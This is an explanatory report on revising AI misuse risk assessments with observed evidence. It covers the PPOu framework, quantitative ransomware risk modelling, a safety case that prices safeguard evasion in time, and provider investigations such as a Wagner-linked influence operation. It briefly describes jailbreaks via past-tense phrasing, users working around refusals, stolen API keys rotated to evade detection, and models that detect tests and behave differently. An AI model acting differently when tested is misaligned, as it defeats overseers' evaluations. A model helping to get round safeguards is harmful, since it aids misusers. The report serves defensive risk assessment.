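# Using evidence of real AI misuse to revise risk assessments

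## Why forecasts of AI misuse need evidence from actual use

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, for example to defraud people, break into computer networks or plan an attack. The companies that develop the most capable models, and the governments that oversee them, judge the danger mostly through anticipatory risk assessments, which estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm before anyone has seen it. To make these estimates, companies and governments imagine who might misuse a model, for what and how, and then test whether the model would help.

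A different kind of evidence, observed misuse, has built up since these models came into wide use. It is evidence that people used, or tried to use, an AI system for a harmful purpose. Much of it comes from providers, the companies that run the models and can see how customers use them. The rest comes from security firms, journalists, public incident databases, and reports that some laws now require. When this evidence conflicts with a forecast, someone has to decide which to believe and what to change.

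### The assessment before release

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, consider a terrorist group that asks a chatbot to help devise a dangerous chemical mixture. A developer worried about that group would go through roughly four steps before releasing the chatbot.

The developer starts with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the system, for what purpose, by which steps and with what harm. Here, the threat actor (the person or group that misuses a system or tries to) is a small group without a trained chemist that wants to injure people in a public place. Its members would have to choose a mixture, obtain the ingredients, prepare it without hurting themselves and deliver it. The developer notes at which of these steps a chatbot could make a difference.

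The next step is a capability evaluation, a controlled test of what the model can do. Chemists may ask the model a fixed set of exam questions. They may also play the terrorists and spend days trying to get a usable answer from it, a practice called red-teaming.

A usable answer alone is not a reason for alarm, because the group might have found the same information elsewhere. The developer therefore estimates uplift, which is the extra harm, speed or success an actor gains from AI compared with the tools available without it. If an ordinary web search would turn up the same instructions just as quickly, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript is unpleasant to read.

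If the uplift looks serious, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder. It can train the model to refuse such requests, or use a classifier, an automated filter that labels requests or answers as allowed or prohibited. It can also ban accounts, or offer the chemistry capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Many developers have written this sequence into a frontier safety framework, a published policy linking levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to write. The frameworks already affect how models are released. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule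 out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The developers did not require a known case of such misuse before adding the safeguards.

Every other step in this sequence depends on the threat model. If it describes the wrong people or the wrong plan, the chemists test the wrong skill, the uplift estimate addresses an irrelevant question, and the filter screens for requests that nobody sends. Yet threat modelling has the least developed methods of any step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the available frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

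### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, developed the PPOu framework to clarify what different kinds of evidence can establish. It examines a malicious use, Y, of a system, X, in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Assessors must first choose Y. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking specialists, looking at past misuse of related technology, reviewing published lists of risks, considering policymakers' concerns, and modelling threats to high-stakes systems.

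At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether X can do Y even once. Red-teaming is the usual method, and some developers also use AI models to probe other models. Researchers do not need proof at this stage. If the chatbot can propose new harmless compounds, it could plausibly propose harmful ones, even though nobody has made it do so. Goldstein and Sastry also recommend a safety margin. A model that falls slightly short may still count as capable, because users can often improve a model after release with further training or added tools.

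A positive test result shows that a misuse is feasible, but a negative result settles much less, because testers who fail to get an answer cannot be sure that the model is unable to give it. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They cite a finding that a model did better on its tasks when the prompt began with "Take a deep breath". If such a small change matters, a small team testing for a few weeks will leave plenty for the public to discover.

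The performance stage concerns how well X does Y, including how reliable it is, how much money and effort it takes, and above all how it compares with the alternatives. Researchers assess this with standard sets of test questions, experiments and models of an attacker's costs. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that a propagandist could use a model to fake constituents' opinions.

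A 2023 exercise at MIT showed the need for a comparison. Students got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with a search engine. In the framework's terms, people read a plausibility result as a performance result. The findings of later studies that did measure uplift were less clear-cut.

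Good performance tests reduce uncertainty about whether a tool is worth using for crime. They don't show who will actually try to use it, or how well those attempts will work against police, spam filters and other defences. More realistic experiments can't close that gap. For example, researchers would have to give a new model to the Internet Research Agency, a Russia-backed propaganda organisation, to find out how the agency would use it.

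The remaining stage is observed use, in which investigators look for people who actually use X for Y. Goldstein and Sastry propose three questions and illustrate them with the terrorists and the chemical mixture.

The first question is how people are applying the system. Investigators might find that the terrorists ask about timing, location and how to communicate within the team, but never about chemistry. A filter tuned to chemical formulas would miss all of those requests.

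Evidence of actual use can also show who is behind the misuse. The people asking about chemical weapons might turn out to work for a state with little chemical expertise of its own. Banning accounts would do little to stop a government, but diplomatic pressure might work.

The remaining question is how often people try to misuse AI. One person who asks once about a chemical weapon poses a different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely and follow up with questions that suggest action offline.

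Answers to these questions let assessors rely on facts about what some adversaries did instead of assumptions about what adversaries would do. But much misuse goes unseen, and the cases that are found may differ from the rest. Observations also become outdated. A group that ignored last year's model may use this year's because the model has improved or the group's intentions have changed. According to the summary by CSET, Goldstein's research centre at Georgetown, the framework addresses the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity, the other half of risk, to other work, though observed cases still give some idea of how severe the harm is.

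Goldstein and Sastry present the stages in order but acknowledge that they overlap in practice, and that the red team may return to testing after a case of real misuse reveals something it had not considered.

### How forecasts go wrong

In the 1980s, US government analysts expected that if the source code for encryption software became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, that threat did not materialise. Instead, criminals used public encryption to hide from detection, for instance while dealing in child sexual abuse material.

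The analysts correctly predicted that a hostile group would find the code useful, but they were wrong about which group and for what purpose. Testing the code could not have revealed these mistakes. Even an accurate study of how much the code would help a Soviet intruder could have led the defenders to prepare for the wrong threat. Goldstein and Sastry tell the story in a few lines and cite no source for it, so it shows what kind of mistake is possible but not how often analysts make it.

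They trace such mistakes partly to mirroring, the habit of assuming that adversaries will misuse a system in the ways the analyst would. A chemist on a red team sees a chemistry problem, but the group in the example may be struggling with logistics or may prefer a method it already knows.

Models also turn out to have capabilities that nobody knew about at release, and the evidence for this has grown since 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world. Some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and act differently in each, so tests may miss a dangerous capability. Safeguards can also fail unexpectedly. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

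The hardest error to guard against is missing a misuse that nobody has imagined. Goldstein and Sastry ask whether an AI system with a synthetic voice and access to a radio could intrude on air traffic channels and cause accidents. If nobody raises the question, no red team looks for the skill and no experimenter checks whether pilots would be fooled. The assessment will then contain no sign of the gap, because a risk that nobody tested for is left out just like one that doesn't exist.

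Forecasts can also be too low. Experts predicting how soon AI would master a well-known set of mathematics problems expected much slower progress than models had made by 2023. Goldstein and Sastry also cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most of the papers had a success rate below 50%. This record is a reason to check forecasts against events, but it does not justify assuming that the truth is always milder than the forecast.

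### Whether rules should wait for demonstrated harm

One response to such fallible forecasts is to stop basing laws on them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and similar ones. The investor Martin Casado wants no new regulatory regime until the risk AI adds over existing computer systems is understood. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them against.

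Only some advocates of this position want less oversight. *Free to Prosper*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, urges Congress to confine itself to risks "where existing laws are demonstrated to come up short". An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) instead compares AI with driving and medicine, which governments regulate through a basic qualification followed by continuing supervision, investigation of incidents and liability for harm. Tests before release would serve as the basic qualification, and most of the effort would go into monitoring AI in use.

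There are good reasons to check forecasts of AI misuse against evidence from actual use. Rules impose burdens, and rules aimed at an imagined threat may fail to address the real one. For example, measures designed to keep encryption code from Soviet intruders would have done little about the criminals who later used it.

The objection to waiting for evidence from actual use is that some harms happen all at once. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and his co-authors argue that this record helped engineers to disregard safety warnings. Nine safe flights were weak evidence of safety, since a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time. If policymakers require proof that a catastrophe can happen before they act, they may not act until one has happened.

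Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed, because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to be wary of who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is wrong.

Casper and his co-authors make a more useful contribution by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to hurry process regulation, since governments get their evidence from registration, monitoring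 reports and incident reports. They consider the burden light because large developers have already promised many of the same practices. Opponents fear that process regulation will lead to heavier rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that if it does, it will be because the information it produced persuaded people that heavier rules were needed.

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, says that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may have passed before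 that evidence becomes clear.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Casper and his co-authors accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. In one of the articles they criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others ask for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, not only observed harm.

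The remaining dispute is mainly about rare and very severe cases. Fraud happens daily and in small amounts, so regulators can learn from experience while the harm stays tolerable. They cannot learn about chemical attacks this way, but they can supplement forecasts with evidence from precursors, or near misses, which are events that caused little or no harm but completed some of the steps towards a serious one. The engineers who launched Challenger had such warnings before they lost it. In AI misuse, a group might ask a chatbot for a chemical recipe, get a refusal and try again under another account. This hurts nobody, but it gives the provider information that no test before release could.

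Such knowledge is of little use unless it reaches the people who wrote the forecast, and that connection is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind commits to revising its list of risk domains at least once a year, but does not describe how a new risk discovered after release would set off fresh threat modelling. A working connection would be a loop of seven steps:

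1. **Write** a threat model definite enough for later events to contradict.
2. **Collect** evidence of misuse from every source that can see some of it.
3. **Classify** the cases in a consistent way, by actor, purpose and method.
4. **Estimate** the detection share, the fraction of all misuse of a given kind that anyone notices and records, and correct the counts for it.
5. **Revise** the forecast where the corrected picture departs from it.
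6. **Decide** which safeguards, tests and thresholds to change.
7. **Report** the findings to governments and other developers, who can use them in their own threat models.

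## Writing a threat model that observations can confirm or contradict

Suppose a developer's entire threat model for cyberattacks reads, "Sophisticated actors could use advanced AI to gain meaningful uplift in offensive operations, with potentially severe consequences." Nothing that happens afterwards can contradict this. The sentence fits whether ransomware attacks double or halve next year, because "could" covers both. An investigator who catches a teenager using a chatbot to break into a school's network cannot tell whether the case supports the threat model, because it doesn't define "sophisticated."

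Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) think the phrase "meaningful uplift", as developers apply it to biological weapons, identifies the right worry but is too loose for anyone to enforce consistently. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. A threat model has to specify quantities if observations are to contradict it.

### From a worry to a chain of quantities

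For most kinds of misuse, four quantities are enough to start with:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives values for these quantities for a crew of about ten criminals who attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. The crew breaks in through an unpatched internet-facing system, copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000.

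They first estimate that, without AI, about ten such crews exist worldwide and each makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The crew gets in 60% of the time. Once in, it has a 50% chance of getting its malicious code to run, then a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, a 65% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of doing the final damage. Multiplying these gives about 11%. The remaining steps seldom fail, and the paper uses an overall figure of about 10%.

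Ten crews making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed about 200 times a year. Roughly 30% of victims pay, so at $100,000 per payment, this one narrow type of attack would yield $6 million a year in ransoms, not counting the victims' recovery costs.

AI could change any of the four quantities. If it raised each by a quarter, annual harm would grow to nearly two and a half times its old level (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4). A forecast of the total alone would not show which quantities had grown, which anyone responding needs to know. More crews are a problem for the police, but whoever patches the software has to deal with a better chance of getting in. The evidence to look for also depends on the quantity, and some of it is much easier to find than the rest.

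| Quantity | Estimate without AI | What investigators can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crews | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Arrests, seized membership lists, groups that publicly name their victims | Crews that nobody has caught |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Break-ins that victims or security firms report | Most failed attempts |
| Chance of success at each step | 50% to 80% at the five hardest steps | The step at which defenders stopped a particular attack | Success rates for each type of attacker and defender |
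| Harm per success | About $100,000 in ransom, plus recovery | Some payments, and costs that victims report | Losses that victims conceal |
| AI's effect on each quantity | None, by definition | What crews ask a provider's model to do | What the same crew would have achieved without AI |

The last row is the hardest to fill. Nobody can watch the same crew attack the same firm with and without AI, so measuring uplift always requires a comparison with something unobserved. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get harder as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, because investigators will find fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Experiments with recruited participants may then be the only way left to measure uplift. Public databases of software vulnerabilities also tend not to record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources have confirmed it.

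Unclear definitions can cause as much trouble as missing data. Murray and colleagues consulted one source that counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per person for the roughly 3,000 people they believe do this work. The source had probably counted every automated scan or email, whereas Murray and colleagues define an attempt as beginning when a crew launches an exploit against a particular system. If a threat model doesn't define "attempt", a count based on either definition could be cited to support it.

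### Nine attack scenarios in numbers

The ransomware crew appears in one of nine scenarios in the paper, which researchers at SaferAI wrote with outside cybersecurity specialists. They described each attack by its attacker, target and route. They classified attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

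Combining these features produces far more scenarios than anyone could model. The team favoured attacks that have been common and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. It also removed near-duplicates and scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur's invoice fraud to state espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

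Because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, a finding that AI helps in most of them reveals little about cyberattacks in general. Their preference for attacks with a history also leaves out any that AI might make possible for the first time. They acknowledge that their method works badly for such cases. It multiplies the number of attackers without AI, so if that number is zero, the result is zero however much AI helps.

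#### The baseline

The baseline describes a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, to break each attack into steps, and generally kept only the tactics whose failure would ruin the whole attack. It then looked for figures in police statements, government advisories, security firms' reports and the press, and a specialist reviewed each scenario.

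The figure of ten crews shows how this worked. The team estimated that about 700 affiliates, meaning individuals or groups who rent ransomware from its developers, were active. It assumed that about 200 of them were skilled crews of about ten people each. It then assumed that 40% of these crews target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of that smaller group get in through a software vulnerability, which leaves nine or ten crews.

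Several of these fractions are little better than guesses, and more extreme but still plausible values give estimates from one crew to forty. But because each fraction is written down, someone with better information can correct it. If police seized an affiliate list and found that only 10% of affiliates were skilled crews, anyone could substitute that figure and recalculate the estimate.

The team had three conflicting estimates of how many attempts each crew makes per year. It got 150 from the amount of work ten people can do, 350 from the record of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a crew would need a payout to stay motivated. It settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

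#### Benchmark scores as risk indicators

To include AI in the calculation, the team needed a measure that rises as models improve, so it chose two capability evaluations. Cybench is a set of about 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real flaws taken from programmes that pay people to report them.

For each quantity, the experts estimated how often a crew with unrestricted access to a model would get past a given step if the model could solve every puzzle up to a given level of difficulty. The link between solving puzzles and getting past a step is weak where the step depends on dealing with people. Neither benchmark tests deception or negotiation, and many of the experts found it hard to infer from a model's skill with code how well it would help a crew extract a ransom.

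#### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited agreed to take part. For every quantity and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Each scenario required 50 of these judgements from each person, so the human experts covered only one, ransomware against smaller firms.

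Their arguments are at least as useful as their numbers. Some thought AI would bring in new crews, who could adapt old ransomware code and work without an established group. Others replied that the main barrier to entry was never technical. The LockBit group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, and a crew needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Evidence could settle this disagreement, because the two sides expect different people to appear in police files.

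For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different kinds of security expert. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its figures for quantities such as the number of crews were up to 70% lower, and the resulting totals could differ by more than a factor of ten. The method used for eight of the nine results may therefore understate the risk.

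#### The Bayesian network

The team joined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark scores are at the top. Arrows lead from them to the number of crews, the number of attempts, each step of the attack and the harm, and these combine into an annual loss. The chance that an attack with n steps succeeds is:

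P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, B is the model's score on the relevant benchmark, and the vertical bar means "given that". An attack ends if any step fails, so each expert only has to estimate how likely a crew that passed one step is to pass the next.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values to estimate the annual loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible annual losses that reflects the uncertainty in the experts' estimates.

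Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent without good reason. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps tend to become easier together. Estimating every link is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. The network accounts for some of these links, because a higher benchmark score can raise the chance of success at many steps at once.

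#### The results

With the best AI of autumn 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still in the "saturated" case, in which a model can solve every task in both benchmarks. The amateur's phishing fraud had the largest relative increase with the autumn 2025 AI. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main one. There was no clear sign that AI would let ransomware crews move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

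In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, the AI available in autumn 2025 appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the shape of the estimates also contributed. The baseline ranges had a long tail on one side, and the simulated experts often returned narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where they expected almost no change. The apparent fall in risk is therefore partly an artefact, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that AI will reduce state espionage.

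Uncertainty generally grew with the AI's capability. Among the human experts, a few very high values raised the average total above the middle half of the results. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggests using them to compare risks and set priorities. It left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, unhindered by the provider's safeguards.

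### Safeguards as a cost in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models that missing part. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The threat actor here is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm, and the project mainly takes time. An AI model shortens the work, but safeguards lengthen it again because the novice has to find ways round them. The longer the project takes, the more people give up.

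The calculation needs four inputs:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year, where an attempt means more than two weeks of effort.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *f(t)* describes how long novices persist, as a distribution over the time *t* that they invest.
- *p(t)* is the chance that a novice who invests time *t* succeeds. It has three versions: without AI, with an AI model that has no safeguards, and with the same model behind safeguards.

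The risk in each of the three situations is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, according to how long each of them keeps going. Uplift is the difference that the released model makes:

U = R(AI with safeguards) − R(no AI)

A developer cannot measure the success curve with safeguards directly, so it shifts the curve without them:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

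*Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day, so making *r* requests takes *r/Q* days. *E(r)* is the number of extra days needed to get them answered despite the safeguards, so the novice reaches the same chance of success that much later. To estimate this delay, the developer pays skilled testers to try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. The developer then adds time for the account bans that a real user would have to work around.

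In an example with invented numbers, ten novices try each year, and five give up after 30 days and five after 90. Without AI, the first group has a 0.1% chance of success and the second 0.5%, which gives 0.03 expected successes a year. An AI model without safeguards raises the chances to 1% and 4%, which gives 0.25 expected successes a year.

Now suppose that safeguards make the novice spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work. After 30 days, the novice has made only 10 days' progress and has, say, a 0.2% chance of success. After 90 days the chance is 1%, which an unhindered novice reached on day 30. Expected successes fall to 0.06 a year, and the uplift is 0.03, compared with 0.22 without safeguards.

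#### What the calculation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, and concede that some are false while maintaining that a developer can make all of them cautious:

1. Novices succeed only if they put in at least two weeks.
2. A fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
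5. Safeguards do not change which requests novices make, or in what order.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The second assumption looks the most doubtful, because it rules out AI attracting people who would otherwise never have tried. Murray and colleagues let the number of actors rise with AI, but here *a* is the same in all three situations. A high value for *a* does not fully fix this. If half of the ten novices in the example had started only because the AI model existed, the true risk without AI would be 0.015 successes a year, and the uplift would be 0.045. The formula would still give 0.03, because it subtracts expected successes from attempts that nobody would have made without AI.

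#### What deployment data could replace

Before release, experts must estimate most of these inputs by judgement. After release, a provider can check several of them against its own records. It can count the accounts that pursue the harmful goal for more than two weeks (*a*), see how long they continue (*f*) and how many requests they make per day (*Q*), and compare their requests with those the testers worked on. It can also measure *E* directly, as the time between the first refusal a user receives and the first useful answer.

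These records omit people who got round the safeguards quickly and unnoticed, so the observed delays will tend to be longer than the true ones. A novice who stops using one model may also have moved to another rather than given up. Deployment data is little help in estimating *D* or the success curves, because successful large-scale attacks are too rare.

Some observations could undermine the whole argument. The developer in the safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In an example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after somebody discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards at once, so a month is quick enough. This holds only because the novices need months to finish. If the provider found in its records that people were getting most of the way in a few days, a one-month correction would be too slow.

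### Why capable models led to a moderate risk rating

A model can score high on a capability evaluation and still pose only a modest risk if the other links in the chain barely change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two Cisco researchers, reached this conclusion in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025). They wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of a job, such as how to fix a fault in a script. The neutral wording concealed the purpose of each question.

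The researchers put the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of them. Gemini's answers were correct 33% of the time, and the other two models' answers were correct slightly more than half the time. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose, compliance dropped to between 64% and 81%.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate after considering who would use such help and what it would change, although a developer that looked only at these scores might have called it high. The answers saved an attacker some time, but the attacker still had to carry out every step, so each attack took only a little less work and attackers could not launch many more of them. A complete beginner could not have assembled the answers into a working attack. Skilled attackers could, but they gained only a quicker way to use techniques they already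 had. In the chain, the number of actors hardly rises, the attempts and the chance of success rise a little, and the harm per success stays about the same.

This reasoning is sensible, but the researchers put no numbers on it. Another analyst could accept every fact and call the risk high, and no later event would show who was right. The researchers did name developments that would change their minds, such as a freely downloadable model without safety training that scored much higher on their questions, or an openly available tool that automated the work of a ransomware attack after the break-in.

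Their paper also reports that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although many people had expected chatbots to cause a surge because they write fluent emails at almost no cost. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw them rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. If that is right, a shortage of web addresses limited phishing more than a shortage of well-written emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for another explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt the new tools.

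Murray and colleagues nevertheless got their largest increase in the phishing scenario, where the simulated experts credited AI with personalising emails and researching victims. The two findings concern different years and models, and targeted invoice fraud differs from bulk phishing. But the later paper makes a testable prediction, because in its scenario the number of attacks rises as well as their chance of success. If the number of invoice frauds by amateurs stayed level while those amateurs had free use of capable models, the predicted rise in attacks would be wrong.

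The models have changed a great deal since February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, and by the autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55%. Late that year Anthropic disrupted what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The models of 2026 are far more capable still.

The moderate rating applied to chatbots that answered one question at a time. It does not carry over to AI agents that perform many steps of an attack by themselves, because these agents save labour and increase the scale of attacks in ways the chatbots did not. Indicators also become less useful as models improve. Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score cannot rise, and an estimate that depends on that score stops responding to new capabilities. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were already worried about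 this, and welcomed more open-ended tests such as the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Naming in advance what would change the estimate

People who model flood risk can compare their predictions with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and the models exist to help prevent them. They suggest checking parts of a risk model when the whole can't be checked. Making such checks possible is the main practical reason to split a threat model into separate quantities. Analysts may never know the annual loss from AI-assisted ransomware with any confidence, but a single seized server can show them how many firms one crew attacked.

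The template below applies this to the ransomware crew. The figures for the case without AI come from Murray and colleagues, but the forecast and thresholds are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Ransomware crews of about ten skilled people |
| Target and route | Firms with 75 to 250 employees, through unpatched systems that face the internet |
| What AI changes | It helps crews find and adapt exploits, so they try more firms and get in more often |
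| Period | January to December 2027 |
| Without AI | 10 crews, 200 attempts each per year, 60% get in |
| Forecast with AI | 12 crews, 300 attempts each per year, 70% get in |
| Who could see it | Providers, firms that investigate break-ins, police |
| Raises the estimate | Seized records show AI-using crews making more than 500 attempts a year, or at least five crews consist of newcomers to ransomware |
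| Lowers the estimate | Records from at least three AI-using crews show 200 attempts a year or fewer, and no more than 60% get in |
| Overturns the threat model | In most cases where investigators can tell what AI did, crews used it for something other than breaking in |
| Changes nothing | No reported cases, in a year when nobody obtained a crew's records or checked for AI use |

The forecast implies that successful entries will roughly double, from 1,200 a year (10 × 200 × 60%) to about 2,500. Some evidence would only raise or lower these numbers, while other evidence would overturn the threat model by showing that its account of the attack is wrong. For example, if crews mostly use AI to sort stolen files or negotiate with victims, a developer that only reduced the 70% would keep testing its models for the wrong skill.

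A team should fix the thresholds before it looks at any cases. Afterwards, it can easily interpret whatever happened as what everyone had expected. If the team cannot defend exact figures, it can use coarse bands that span orders of magnitude, such as "10 to 100 crews", which observations can still contradict. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the paper on cyber risk, mentions this approach among earlier proposals.

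The forecast should also be a best guess. Safety cases such as the one by Clymer and colleagues deliberately use pessimistic inputs, which makes sense when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But a claim that there are *at most* 40 crews is still true if there turn out to be only two. A developer that records only the cautious figure will never learn that its safeguards are aimed at a much smaller problem than it feared, so it needs to record its best guess as well.

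Finally, the period needs an end date because attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p became known for stealing and encrypting its victims' files, but now it increasingly steals them without encrypting them. A scenario that requires encryption would miss many of its attacks, and the lower count would look like a drop in attacks.

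## Collecting evidence of misuse, and what each source can see

A ransomware crew that uses AI leaves evidence in several places. The AI provider has the requests the crew typed, and the victim has server logs and perhaps some leftover malware. Someone may have advertised stolen passwords on a criminal forum, and a journalist may report that a factory had to close. Nobody normally holds all of this evidence, so the provider rarely learns whether the attack worked, and the victim rarely learns whether AI was involved.

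### How a provider investigates

Providers have the most detailed evidence, because they can read what people asked a model to do and in what order. They can also get it early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, points out that a social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating. Anthropic may notice it while someone is still using Claude to choose targets and write the material.

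Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps its investigators take: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case from the Central African Republic illustrates this process.

Detection can start with automated tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources. In one case, Anthropic's investigators examined an account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to write daily content for a local radio station and told it to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. The user also had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, and produced forged defence ministry documents. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user switched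 to stories with anonymous sources.

The investigators attributed the activity by linking the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Anthropic says has been under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service since late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who the people were. Anthropic removed the account and used the operation's patterns of behaviour to build automated detections that would flag similar accounts. In the remaining step, the findings can be shared with governments, other companies or the public.

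A ban stops the misuse on one service, but the provider can then no longer see what the person does. Even before a ban, the provider's logs are incomplete. Anthropic cannot follow an influence operation once it goes live, so it relies on public sources and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. It reports reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, a single community on a single platform, to Category Six. It put the radio operation in Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it, which Claude's logs could not have shown.

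The logs can also point to the wrong person. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The month-long campaign used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker's tool switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anyone counting accounts would have seen several customers behaving oddly rather than one attacker.

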